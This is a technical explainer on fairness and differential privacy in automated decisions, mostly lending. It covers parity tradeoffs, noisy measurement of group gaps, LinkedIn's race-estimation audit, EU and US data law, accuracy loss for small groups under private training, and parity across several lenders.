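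| | Applicants | Would repay | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong record | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Group A, weak record | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group B, strong record | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Group B, weak record | 300 | 135 | 45% |

If the lender approves everyone, it is right about 520 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses only the 300 people in group B with weak records. Of these, 165 would default and 135 would repay, so the rule is right about 550 applicants, or 68.75%. But it approves all the repayers in group A and only 75 of the 210 in group B, a true positive rate of 36% for group B.

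To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender must refuse the same share of repayers in both groups. For each percentage point of repayers it refuses, it gains about half a correct decision in group B but loses about two in group A, because at least 75% of every kind of applicant in group A would repay. The lender therefore makes the most correct decisions by approving everyone.

Pinzón and colleagues note that their general method does not extend to demographic parity, but parity has the same effect in this example. The groups are the same size, so for each person refused in group B, parity requires refusing one in group A. Refusing someone in group B with a weak record prevents 0.1 mistakes on average, while refusing someone in group A adds at least 0.5.

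The conflict with equal opportunity arises only when repayment is uncertain, since a perfect classifier always satisfies that criterion.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that for some populations, no lending rule is both fair and useful, even if the lender knows everything about the population. Agarwal's theorem applies to an algorithm that has to work on every population, and it rules out useful classifiers even on populations where a classifier could be both fair and useful.

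Pinzón and colleagues also show that equal opportunity allows a classifier better than a constant one if each group includes some people whose repayment probability is above one-half and some whose probability is below it. The example does not meet this condition, because nobody in group A has a probability below one-half.

The same condition is enough for demographic parity. If refusing everyone is the better constant rule, the lender can improve on it by approving the same small share of each group, chosen from people above one-half. If approving everyone is better, the lender can improve on it by refusing the same small share of each group, chosen from people below one-half. Both groups in the loan threshold example meet the condition.

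## Measuring the parity gap when group membership is private

To check demographic parity, a lender needs some information about who belongs to which group, but it doesn't need to know who repaid. The lender with 300 applicants approved 156 of them. If it knew only that 200 were in group A and 100 in group B, the approval rates could be 78% for A and zero for B, or 28% for A and 100% for B. A few rules, such as approving everyone or holding a lottery, satisfy parity whatever the groups are, but they are useless for lending.

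The lender can measure the parity gap from the size of each group and the number approved in each, without keeping each person's group on file. These four totals can still reveal information about an individual if they are exact, so a private measurement adds noise to them.

### Noise in one group's approval rate

Suppose the group sizes are public and the lender wants to publish group B's approval rate. Changing one applicant's decision changes the number approved by 1, so it changes the rate by 1/n, where n is the size of the group. Laplace noise of width 1/(nε) therefore satisfies pure differential privacy. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its width, so here it is

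√2/(nε).

With 100 people in group B and ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise added to the group's rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The true rate is 36%, and the published rate would differ from it by more than 10 points 37% of the time.

The table compares this noise with sampling error, the chance variation in the approval rate of a group of that size if each person has a 36% chance of approval. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

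| People in group B | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.5 |

The privacy noise shrinks as 1/n, where n is the group size, but sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. At ε = 0.1, privacy noise is the main source of error for a group of 100 and a minor one for a group of 10,000.

The published parity gap contains the noise from both groups' rates. For this lender at ε = 0.1, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The true gap is 24 points, so group B's published rate has a 6% chance of being the higher of the two. If the lender had exact parity, its published rates would still differ by 11.7 points on average, so an auditor has to allow for the noise before calling a gap a violation.

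These figures assume that each person's decision is private but the group sizes are public. If group membership is also private, changing one record can move a person from group A to group B. That changes a count in each group, so the lender must double the noise on every count. At ε = 0.1, the noise on the number approved in group B would have a standard deviation of 28 people, compared with a true number of 36.

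### The square-root-of-sites penalty

Suppose ten banks each have 100 applicants from group B. If they all trust one holder with their records, the holder adds noise once to a rate based on 1,000 people, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

If the banks do not trust anyone, each adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 points to its own rate. Averaging the ten rates cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of √10, to 4.5 points. This is still more than three times the error with a trusted holder.

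The same reasoning applies to K sites with n group members in total. Each site adds noise with variance 2/ε² to its count, so the variance of the total is 2K/ε². Dividing the total by n gives a rate whose noise has a standard deviation of

√(2K)/(nε),

which is √K times the noise from a trusted holder. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 100 sites would bring the error back to 14 points, as if only 100 people had been counted at one site. To match the trusted holder's accuracy, the ten banks would need about 3,200 applicants from group B instead of 1,000, or an ε of 0.32 instead of 0.1.

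Encryption that reveals only the sum can remove the penalty. Each of the ten banks then adds noise with a tenth of the usual variance, so the sum has as much noise as a trusted holder would add. But each bank depends on the others, because if nine banks reveal their noise, the tenth bank's data is protected only by its own small share.

Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, use encryption of this kind but have every site add the full noise. This protects a site even if the others collude, but incurs the square-root-of-sites penalty. They set the noise as if one record could change only one count, so if a person's group can change, the privacy protection is half as strong as stated.

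In a test on 30 simulated hospitals, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care had a parity gap of 23.1 points between white and non-white patients. Training with the parity checks reduced the gap to 3.1 points and lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.1%. With 100 sites, each check took about three minutes, compared with 25 hours for a simpler use of encryption.

Sites can do more with noisy counts than measure a gap: FDP-Fair, a federated algorithm, uses them to set each group's cutoff.

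### How strict privacy can be before a gap becomes undetectable

Ali and colleagues also state a lower bound. Any method that verifies the parity gap to within τ must, they claim, have

ε ≥ 2/(τn),

where n is the size of the smaller group. For a group of 100 and a tolerance of 5 points, ε would have to be at least 0.4. Their proof compares two datasets that differ in one person's record, and it does not support this limit.

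The proof assumes that the tolerance τ is smaller than 1/n. For a group of 100, τ must be below one percentage point, where the formula requires an ε above 2. The proof does not cover a tolerance of 5 points.

The proof also assumes that changing the record moves the gap by at least about 1/n, but it can move the gap by much less. If a lender refuses everyone, moving a person from one group to the other leaves the gap at zero. In the records of the lender with 300 applicants, moving one refused applicant from group A to group B raises the gap by 0.7 points, not 1. The mistake can be fixed because a lower bound needs only one pair of datasets with a large enough change.

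The last step has a more serious problem. Ali and colleagues claim that telling the two datasets apart with an advantage of τn requires ε ≥ 2/(τn). The advantage is the difference between a method's probabilities of giving a particular answer on the two datasets. Pure differential privacy keeps this difference to at most ε/2, so an advantage of τn requires ε ≥ 2τn. The published formula divides by τn where it should multiply.

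A different argument does give a limit of about the same size. Suppose a method must be within 5 points of the true gap at least 95% of the time. In the lender's records, 36 of the 100 people in group B were approved and the gap is 24 points. If the lender had approved 47, the gap would be 13 points. No answer is within 5 points of both gaps. The method must therefore give an answer near 24 at least 95% of the time on the first dataset and at most 5% of the time on the second. The datasets differ in 11 records, and each can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so

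0.95 ≤ e^(11ε) × 0.05,

which requires an ε of at least 0.27.

Laplace noise achieves this accuracy at ε = 0.6 if group A's rate is already known, so the true limit is between 0.27 and 0.6. The 0.4 from Ali and colleagues happens to fall in that range, but a limit also has to state how often the method may fail. At ε = 0.3, below their limit, Laplace noise keeps the error within 5 points 78% of the time. For a group of 1,000, the true limit is between 0.03 and 0.06, so an auditor can combine strict privacy with a precise check if even the smaller group is large.

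### LinkedIn's system

Many companies do not know which groups people belong to. LinkedIn, for example, knows the race or ethnicity of only the roughly 6% of its US members who chose to answer a survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company still tests its ranking systems for racial differences.

LinkedIn estimates probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories from a member's surname and ZIP code, using 2010 census tables. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in the member's ZIP code. The weights are 0.3 × 4 and 0.7 × 1, so the member has a 63% probability of being Black and 37% of being white. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which Osoba and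 colleagues think is probably untrue.

LinkedIn splits each member across categories by probability instead of assigning them to one. The member in the example counts as 0.63 of a person in the average for Black members and 0.37 in the average for white members. A group's estimated rate is the sum of p × y divided by the sum of p, where p is each member's probability of belonging to the group and y is their outcome, such as 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one.

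Two teams calculate these averages without seeing each other's data. A testing team has the race probabilities and a product team has the outcomes.

1. The testing team encrypts its member IDs and race probabilities and sends them to the product team, which encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them.
2. The product team encrypts its own IDs and outcomes and sends them to the testing team, which adds its encryption to the IDs. The order of the two encryptions does not matter, so a member has the same double-encrypted ID in both tables.
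3. The testing team matches the rows, deletes the IDs, and multiplies each encrypted outcome by the race probabilities. It can add up the results without decrypting the outcomes.
4. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get the group averages.

Differential privacy covers only the survey answers. Before the calculation, LinkedIn randomly changes 5.26% of them to another category, which corresponds to ε = 4.5. At that level, changing one answer can make a result up to 90 times as likely. Osoba and colleagues say this ε is at the high end of the range that researchers consider a strong guarantee on its own. They also rely on encryption, deletion and minimum group sizes, and add no noise to the final averages.

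A stricter ε would make the answers almost useless. At ε = 0.1, a survey answer would stay correct 18% of the time, compared with 17% for picking one of the six categories at random. The square-root-of-sites penalty is at its most extreme here, since each member is in effect a separate site.

Osoba and colleagues checked whether a system that ranks members placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high among the top six positions. They also compared the quality of another system's item recommendations across all six categories. They found no statistically significant difference in either test. Neither test measures demographic parity, because both depend on how relevant the ranked results turned out to be.

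The same method can estimate the kind of rates that parity compares. Osoba and colleagues estimated that 23.3% of white and 21.9% of Black members in a random US sample held senior roles. An earlier analysis of survey respondents alone had found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the groups is similar in both analyses, but both rates were about 11 points higher among survey respondents, which suggests that the respondents were not typical.

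### The errors LinkedIn accepts

Encryption adds almost no error. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was correct to within 0.0003. Estimating race is a much larger source of error. When surnames and ZIP codes predict race poorly, each member counts almost equally towards every group, and the measured gap shrinks towards zero.

The measured gap can be much smaller than the true gap even when the group-membership probabilities are correct. Suppose half of a lender's applicants each have an 80% chance of being in group A and the other half a 20% chance, with everyone else in group B. In both halves, the lender approves 60% of group A members and 36% of group B members, so it approves 55.2% of the first half and 40.8% of the second. Weighting applicants by their probability of being in each group gives estimated approval rates of 52.3% for group A and 43.7% for group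 B. The estimated gap is 8.6 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 24.

LinkedIn's confidence intervals do not reflect this error, since they cover only chance variation in which members are in the sample. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when two groups' intervals do not overlap, which can miss differences that a standard test would find significant, because the intervals can overlap slightly even then. The results are therefore weak evidence that the true differences are small.

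The tests also leave out members outside the US and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. In the recommendation test, every group's quality score was less than 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because of these exclusions.

### Whether a measured gap holds for new applicants

Even an exactly measured gap may not hold for new people if the lender used the same records to choose its model. If it tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small partly by chance.

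Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove that this error is small when the model contains little information about the records. Let κ be an upper limit on that information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population. On average, the measured gap differs from the gap in the whole population by at most

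(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √((κ + ln 2)/(2n)),

where n is now the number of records in both groups together. The theorem uses the true group shares. Estimating them from the records adds some further error.

If a lender chooses among 1,000 models that it fixed before seeing the records, its choice can reveal at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information about them. With 10,000 records and equal groups, the measured gap is on average within 7.8 points of the true one. If one group makes up 10% of the population, this limit rises to 21.7 points. Lowering the limit to 5 points would require about 24,000 records with equal groups and 188,000 with the smaller group at 10%.

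Differential privacy can help here because it limits how much a trained model reveals. With independent records, pure differential privacy limits this information to ε²n/2 nats, a standard result. For 10,000 records and equal groups, the limit on the error is then 3.1 points at ε = 0.01 and 20 points at ε = 0.1. These are worst-case limits, and privacy as strict as ε = 0.01 may make the model inaccurate.

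Zamani and colleagues point out that a model can reveal almost nothing about who is in which group and still fit the other features of the sample so closely that its measured gap is misleading. Their κ therefore covers features and group membership together. If a developer checks the gap after every update and uses each result to choose the next step, the information from all the checks adds up.

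A lender can avoid most of this problem by measuring the gap on people whose records it did not use to choose the model. With 5,000 such applicants from each group, sampling error in the gap has a standard deviation of at most one percentage point. The theorem matters most when the smaller group has too few members to set some aside for this measurement. It does not limit the size of the gap, since a model can have a large gap that the lender measures accurately.

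### The law on collecting group data

European data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which took effect on July 27, 2026. Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

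The conditions remain strict. An organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data and their reuse, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also use state-of-the-art privacy measures, though Article 4a does not mention differential privacy or set a value for ε.

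Another condition forbids other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This appears to prevent ten banks from sending customers' ethnic data to a trusted holder, the arrangement that avoids the square-root-of-sites penalty. Noisy or encrypted totals may be acceptable, but the article does not address them.

For most organizations, Article 4a is a permission, not a duty. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk obligations for uses such as credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

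US credit rules restrict the collection of group data more directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask about ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical summary from the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes in the April 2026 rule. They concern disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, not data collection.

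Small-business loans are another exception. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect the race, sex and ethnicity of a business's main owners, and lenders must comply with the CFPB's revised rules for doing so from January 1, 2028. For credit cards and car loans, a lender that wants to check parity by race usually has to estimate applicants' race. Fair-lending analysts have used the same surname-and-location method as LinkedIn, so their estimates can understate a gap in the same way.

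## Private training on imbalanced data: which groups lose accuracy

A lender that wants a private model usually adds noise during training, which lowers the model's accuracy. Accuracy usually falls most for small groups and groups whose outcomes are hard to predict. This can widen the parity gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged, because the gap depends on which mistakes the model makes.

### Private gradient descent

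A model such as a neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model is about one record, and the record's gradient points in the direction of parameter change that would raise that loss fastest. Ordinary training repeatedly averages the gradients of a random batch of records and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Records that the model predicts badly tend to have longer gradients, so they have more influence on the parameters.

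Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits each record's pull:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient.
2. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a threshold C to length C, without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for each parameter. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.
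4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small step the opposite way.

Clipping limits how much one person can change the total, and the noise hides a change of that size. The overall ε grows with the number of training steps. The method needs a δ above zero, so Agarwal's theorem about constant classifiers does not apply to it.

### A batch with two groups

Suppose the lender draws a batch of 95 applicants from group A and 5 from group B. The model already predicts group A fairly well, so gradients for applicants in group A have length 1, while those for applicants in group B have length 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, one parameter affects only group A's predictions, another affects only group B's, and all gradients within a group point in the same direction. The lender sets C = 1 and z = 5.

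| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the batch | 95 | 5 |
| Total pull before clipping | 95 | 50 |
| Total pull after clipping | 95 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the step goes the wrong way | almost 0% | 16% |

Clipping leaves group A's contribution to the combined step unchanged and removes 90% of group B's. As a result, the angle between the combined step and the step group A alone would produce falls from 28 degrees to 3. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes this effect as gradient misalignment. The noise then harms group B more, because it is as large as the group's remaining contribution.

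Raising the clipping threshold C would not protect group B from the noise. At C = 10 the lender clips nobody, but the noise grows to 50. Group B's pull is also 50, so its step still goes the wrong way 16% of the time, and group A's step now goes the wrong way 3% of the time. For any threshold up to 10, group B's pull divided by the noise is 5/z, which for a given z depends only on how many of its members are in the batch.

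Real groups share many patterns, so group B also benefits from what the model learns from group A. Group B loses the most accuracy on patterns that only it has.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were the first to show this effect, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). The table lists four of their tasks, all with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Task | Large group | Small group | ε |
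|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photos of faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | under 10 |
| Positive or negative tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Type of animal in a photo | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 |
| Handwritten digits | about 6,000 images of each other digit | 500 images of the digit 8 | 6.23 |

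In each task, private training reduced accuracy more for the small group. For digits, accuracy fell from 97% to 77% on the 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on the 2s.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the digits to separate the effects of clipping and noise. With either one alone, the model classified about 93% of the 8s correctly. With both, it classified about 77% correctly. They suggest that unclipped gradients were large enough to outweigh the noise, and that the model could still learn from clipped gradients when there was no noise. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but also raised ε.

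Accuracy loss depended on more than group size. Reptiles were fairly rare among the animal photos, but the private model still recognized them well. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov predicted age for 72 combinations of age, gender and skin color, private training reduced accuracy most for the combinations that the non-private model already predicted least accurately.

The researchers created the shortage of 8s themselves. To make the tweets easier to classify, they also gave 90% of them an emoji that revealed the tweet's group and sentiment, so the tweet result is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on real tweets.

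### Later work on clipping, group size and public data

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies that followed. Farrand and colleagues found that groups lost unequal amounts of accuracy even with small imbalances and loose privacy guarantees. Xu and colleagues found that a group with more records than the others can lose the most accuracy if its gradients are larger.

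Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a mathematical account for a simple neural network. Their upper limit on a group's loss includes a term for privacy noise that is inversely proportional to three quantities:

- the group's share of the data;
- the fraction of its gradients that clipping leaves intact;
- the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise.

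If a group's share falls to a tenth of its previous value and nothing else changes, this term becomes ten times as large. The theory also predicts unequal losses within a single class. In a test on handwritten digits at ε = 3, the digits that the private model misclassified were more often badly written.

Stricter privacy makes the losses much larger. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, trained models at ε = 1 and compared the standard method with their own, which draws more records from groups the model predicts badly. Using the same few records more often would weaken those people's privacy, so the method also lowers the group's clipping threshold to keep the guarantee constant. The table shows accuracy averaged over groups and accuracy in the worst group.

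| Dataset | Standard: average | Standard: worst | Adaptive: average | Adaptive: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with few 8s | 84.8% | 20.4% | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 67.8% | 16.7% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Bank fraud | 50.0% | 0.9% | 57.8% | 46.3% |

The adaptive method raised accuracy in the worst group without lowering the average, which means much of the standard method's inequality was avoidable. But the method needs to know each person's group, and its privacy guarantee does not hide that information. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also note that privacy still limits how much a very small group can contribute, as in the example with five applicants.

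Training first on public data can help too. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, started with a network trained on 14 million public photos and trained it privately on chest X-rays at ε = 8. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset of 377,000 X-rays, AUC was 79.5% with privacy and 81.1% without. Differences between age, sex and race groups were on average no larger in the private model, whatever the size of the group. Berrada and colleagues caution that this might not hold below some minimum group size.

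Public data do not always help. Xu and Chen trained a network on upright images, then trained it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects and animals, was 91% without rotation and 37% with a rotation of 67.5 degrees. Some of that drop may come from the rotation itself rather than from private training.

### How much careful tuning helps

Many early studies chose training settings, such as the step size, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, that worked best for ordinary training and reused them for private training. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argued that this made private models look worse than necessary. They searched for the best settings for each kind of training on five datasets about people, including Adult and COMPAS. Differences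 between groups in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive value were typically smaller in the best private models than in the best ordinary ones, or stayed negligible.

Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 private settings on each. Tuning always made the private model more accurate overall, but it reduced the difference in accuracy between groups on only three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and a set of bar exam results. Tuning is worth doing, but a developer cannot rely on it to remove the difference. It also weakens the privacy protection, because the chosen settings depend on the records and so reveal something about them.

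### A limit that shrinks as the data grow

If a model is simple and the dataset is large, private training can barely change its fairness. Mangold and colleagues proved this in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, under three main assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex, so there is a single best model and the loss rises at a minimum rate away from it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters qualifies, but neural networks generally do not.
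- The loss changes at no more than a fixed rate as the parameters change.
- The confidence margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, also changes at a limited rate.

The proof has two steps. First, with high probability, the noise moves the private model only a short distance from the best ordinary model. Second, a small movement cannot change the prediction for anyone whose confidence margin is wide. Ignoring logarithmic terms, each group's fairness measure therefore changes by at most

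constant × √p/(nε),

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. The constant is smaller when the model predicts the people in the group with wide margins.

Demographic parity is measured here as the difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the rate for everyone. At ε = 1, with 99% probability, private training changes this difference by at most 9.75 points, averaged over the two sexes, in a dataset of 182,339 celebrity photos, and by at most 0.26 points in a US census survey with 1,498,050 records. The limits for the change in the parity gap between the sexes are twice as high, at 19.5 and 0.52 points. The survey has about eight times as many records as the photo dataset, but its limit is 37 times lower, partly because its model uses 9 features instead of 38.

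The theorem is consistent with the experiments on digits, which used a neural network with 431,000 parameters. Even if the formula applied to that network, √p would be about 100 times as large as for a model with 38 parameters.

The guarantee also only limits how far the private model's parity gap can be from the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model has a gap of 24 points, the private one will have a similar gap. This can be useful in an audit, because a company can give the auditor a private copy of its model, and the auditor can use the limit to bound how far the original's gap is from the copy's.

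### Unequal accuracy and the parity gap

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes fairness within one model, such as demographic parity, from the unequal loss of accuracy among groups that privacy causes. Measuring that loss requires comparing each group's accuracy in models trained with and without privacy.

The lender with 300 applicants shows how the two can differ. It approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B. Suppose private training does not change the decisions for group A but adds mistakes among the 100 people in group B.

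| Extra mistakes in group B | Error rate in B | Approval rate in B | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 36% | 24 |
| 10 more repayers refused | 26% | 26% | 34 |
| 5 more repayers refused, 5 more defaulters approved | 26% | 36% | 24 |
| 10 more defaulters approved | 26% | 46% | 14 |
| 30 more defaulters approved | 46% | 66% | 6, in favor of B |

The three middle rows have the same error rate but different parity gaps, because wrong approvals raise a group's approval rate and wrong refusals lower it.

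Demelius and colleagues found the same mismatch in real data. The table shows whether private training, run with the best settings for ordinary training, made each measure significantly worse on the five datasets with demographic or similar groups.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Larger difference in accuracy | Larger parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men and women | yes | yes |
| Bar exam results | men and women | no | no |
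| COMPAS | men and women | yes | no |
| Employment survey | people with and without difficulty seeing | no | yes |
| Celebrity faces | people with and without eyeglasses | yes | no |

On the COMPAS dataset, a private model predicted that nobody would be rearrested, so Demelius and colleagues could not compute its predictive value. The model had no parity gap because it made the same prediction for everyone, which also made its predictions useless.

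The bank fraud test had nearly the same outcome. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues divided customers into four groups by age (under or over 50) and whether the case was fraudulent. The standard private model labeled almost everyone "not fraudulent", so it was right about nearly all the honest customers and wrong about nearly all the fraudulent ones, which explains the average of 50%. It still nearly satisfied demographic parity, because both age groups had almost the same rate of fraud alerts.

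Private training can therefore push a model towards giving the same output for every input, even without a fairness requirement. Farrand and colleagues also saw fairness improve under tight privacy as the model became more random. If a parity gap shrinks after private training, a lender should check the error rates before counting the change as an improvement.

### Dividing money with noisy counts

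Privacy noise can also affect groups unequally when no one trains a model. The US government distributes about $6.5 billion in basic education grants based on the number of children from poor families in each school district. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* simulated these grants for New York with noisy counts. Small districts typically received too much and large ones too little, with some losing up to $42,000.

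The paper proves that noise with an average of zero does not bias a grant if its formula is linear, but can if the formula is curved. The formula for a district's share is curved because the noise also affects the total in the denominator. If two districts have 10 and 90 eligible children, and noise adds or subtracts 5 from each count with equal chance, the smaller district's average share is 9.8% instead of 10%. This curvature does not explain the pattern in New York.

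A likelier cause is replacing negative counts with zero. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, a district with 2 eligible children would have an average published count of 6.1, while a district with 1,000 would still average 1,000. Because the budget is fixed, small districts gain at the expense of large ones.

Adjustments made after noise is added may work against small communities. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) cites an estimate that differential privacy in the 2020 census lowered the population counts of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average. Noise that averages zero cannot cause such a drop by itself, so a later step would have to be the cause, such as forcing local counts to add up to fixed state totals.

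Privacy noise also affects groups unequally when a decision depends on a cutoff, because groups just above the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly excluded than groups well above it. Under one test, a jurisdiction must provide ballots in a minority language if more than 10,000 of its residents speak that language and have limited English. At ε = 0.1, a jurisdiction with 10,005 such residents has a 30% chance that its published count falls short. With 10,100 such residents, the chance is about 0.002%.

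Older ways to protect published tables, such as hiding small counts and swapping records between areas, do not avoid these problems. *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems* (2023) proves that Laplace noise is at least as fair as differentially private versions of both methods, when fairness means that every count has a similar bias.

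## Two lenders: parity at each site against parity overall

A model that several lenders train together can satisfy parity at every lender but not over all their applicants, or over all their applicants but not at every lender. In both examples below, two lenders know exactly who will repay, so a perfect classifier exists and the parity requirement causes every mistake.

### Lenders with different customers

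Lender 1 has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 60% of each group would repay. Lender 2 has 100 from group A and 900 from group B, and 30% of each group would repay. The table shows which applicants a perfect classifier approves.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 540 of 900 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Lender 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Both lenders | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

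Local parity does not reduce accuracy here, because each lender already approves both groups at the same rate. The global parity gap is 24 percentage points, because most of group B applies to the lender whose applicants repay less often.

Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants that fall, but women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments the paper shows. The overall difference arose because men and women applied to different departments.

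Under global parity, the lenders' overall error is at least 12%, or 240 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. The groups' overall base rates are 57% and 33%, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound the two groups' error rates add up to at least 24%. The groups are the same size, so the overall error is at least half of that. The lenders can reach this minimum if lender 1 refuses 120 repayers from group A and lender 2 approves 120 defaulters from group B. Together they then approve 45% of each group.

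This breaks local parity. Lender 1 now approves 47% of group A and 60% of group B, and lender 2 approves 30% and 43%. Each lender favors group B by 13.3 points. With only 240 mistakes, the larger of the two local gaps cannot be smaller than 13.3 points.

To satisfy both kinds of parity, lender 1 must approve the same share r₁ of both groups, and lender 2 the same share r₂. The overall approval rate is then 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂ in group A and 0.1r₁ + 0.9r₂ in group B, so

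global gap = 0.8 · |r₁ − r₂|.

The gap is zero only if both lenders approve the same share r of their applicants. Lender 1's error is then at least 60% − r and lender 2's at least r − 30%. The two errors add up to at least 30 points, and the lenders are the same size, so the overall error is at least 15%. Any common rate between 30% and 60% allows an overall error of exactly 15%. At 45%, lender 1 refuses 150 people who would repay and lender 2 approves 150 who would default.

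The factor 0.8 is the share of group A that applies to lender 1 (90%) minus the share of group B that does (10%). If the shares were 60% and 40%, the factor would be 0.2 and the perfect classifier's global gap would be 6 points.

If a regulator allowed a global gap of 5 percentage points, the minimum error would fall from 12% to 9.5% under the global requirement alone, and from 15% to 11.9% if the lenders also had to satisfy local parity exactly.

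### Lenders with opposite base rates

Suppose each lender has 500 applicants from each group. At lender 1, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. At lender 2, the rates are reversed.

A perfect classifier approves 450 of the 1,000 people in each group, so global parity is possible without any errors. But its approval rate is 30 points higher for group A at lender 1 and 30 points higher for group B at lender 2. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, local parity requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 30% at each lender. Because the groups are the same size, each lender misclassifies at least 15% of its applicants. A lender can reach this minimum by approving both groups at any common rate between 30% and 60%.

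Requiring global parity as well as parity at each lender does not reduce accuracy any further. Both lenders have the same mix of groups, so if each approves the two groups at the same rate, the groups' overall approval rates are equal too.

| Requirement | Minimum error, different customers | Minimum error, opposite base rates |
|---|---|---|
| No parity | 0% | 0% |
| Local parity only | 0% | 15% |
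| Global parity only | 12% | 0% |
| Both | 15% | 15% |

The argument for local parity is that each person encounters the model at one site. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals with different patients that jointly train a model to detect brain tumors. A patient harmed by the model's bias at one hospital gains nothing from the opposite bias at another. Likewise, an applicant from group B at lender 1 does not benefit if lender 2 favors group B.

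Global parity matters more to someone concerned with how credit is distributed across a whole market. When the two lenders have different customers, group B makes up half of the applicants but receives 37% of the loans, even though neither lender treats it worse than group A.

### When the lenders are unsure who will repay

As in the loan threshold example, parity can reduce accuracy much less when the lenders know only each applicant's probability of repaying. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the most accurate rule under local and global limits together. This rule extends the one in that example, which has one cutoff per group.

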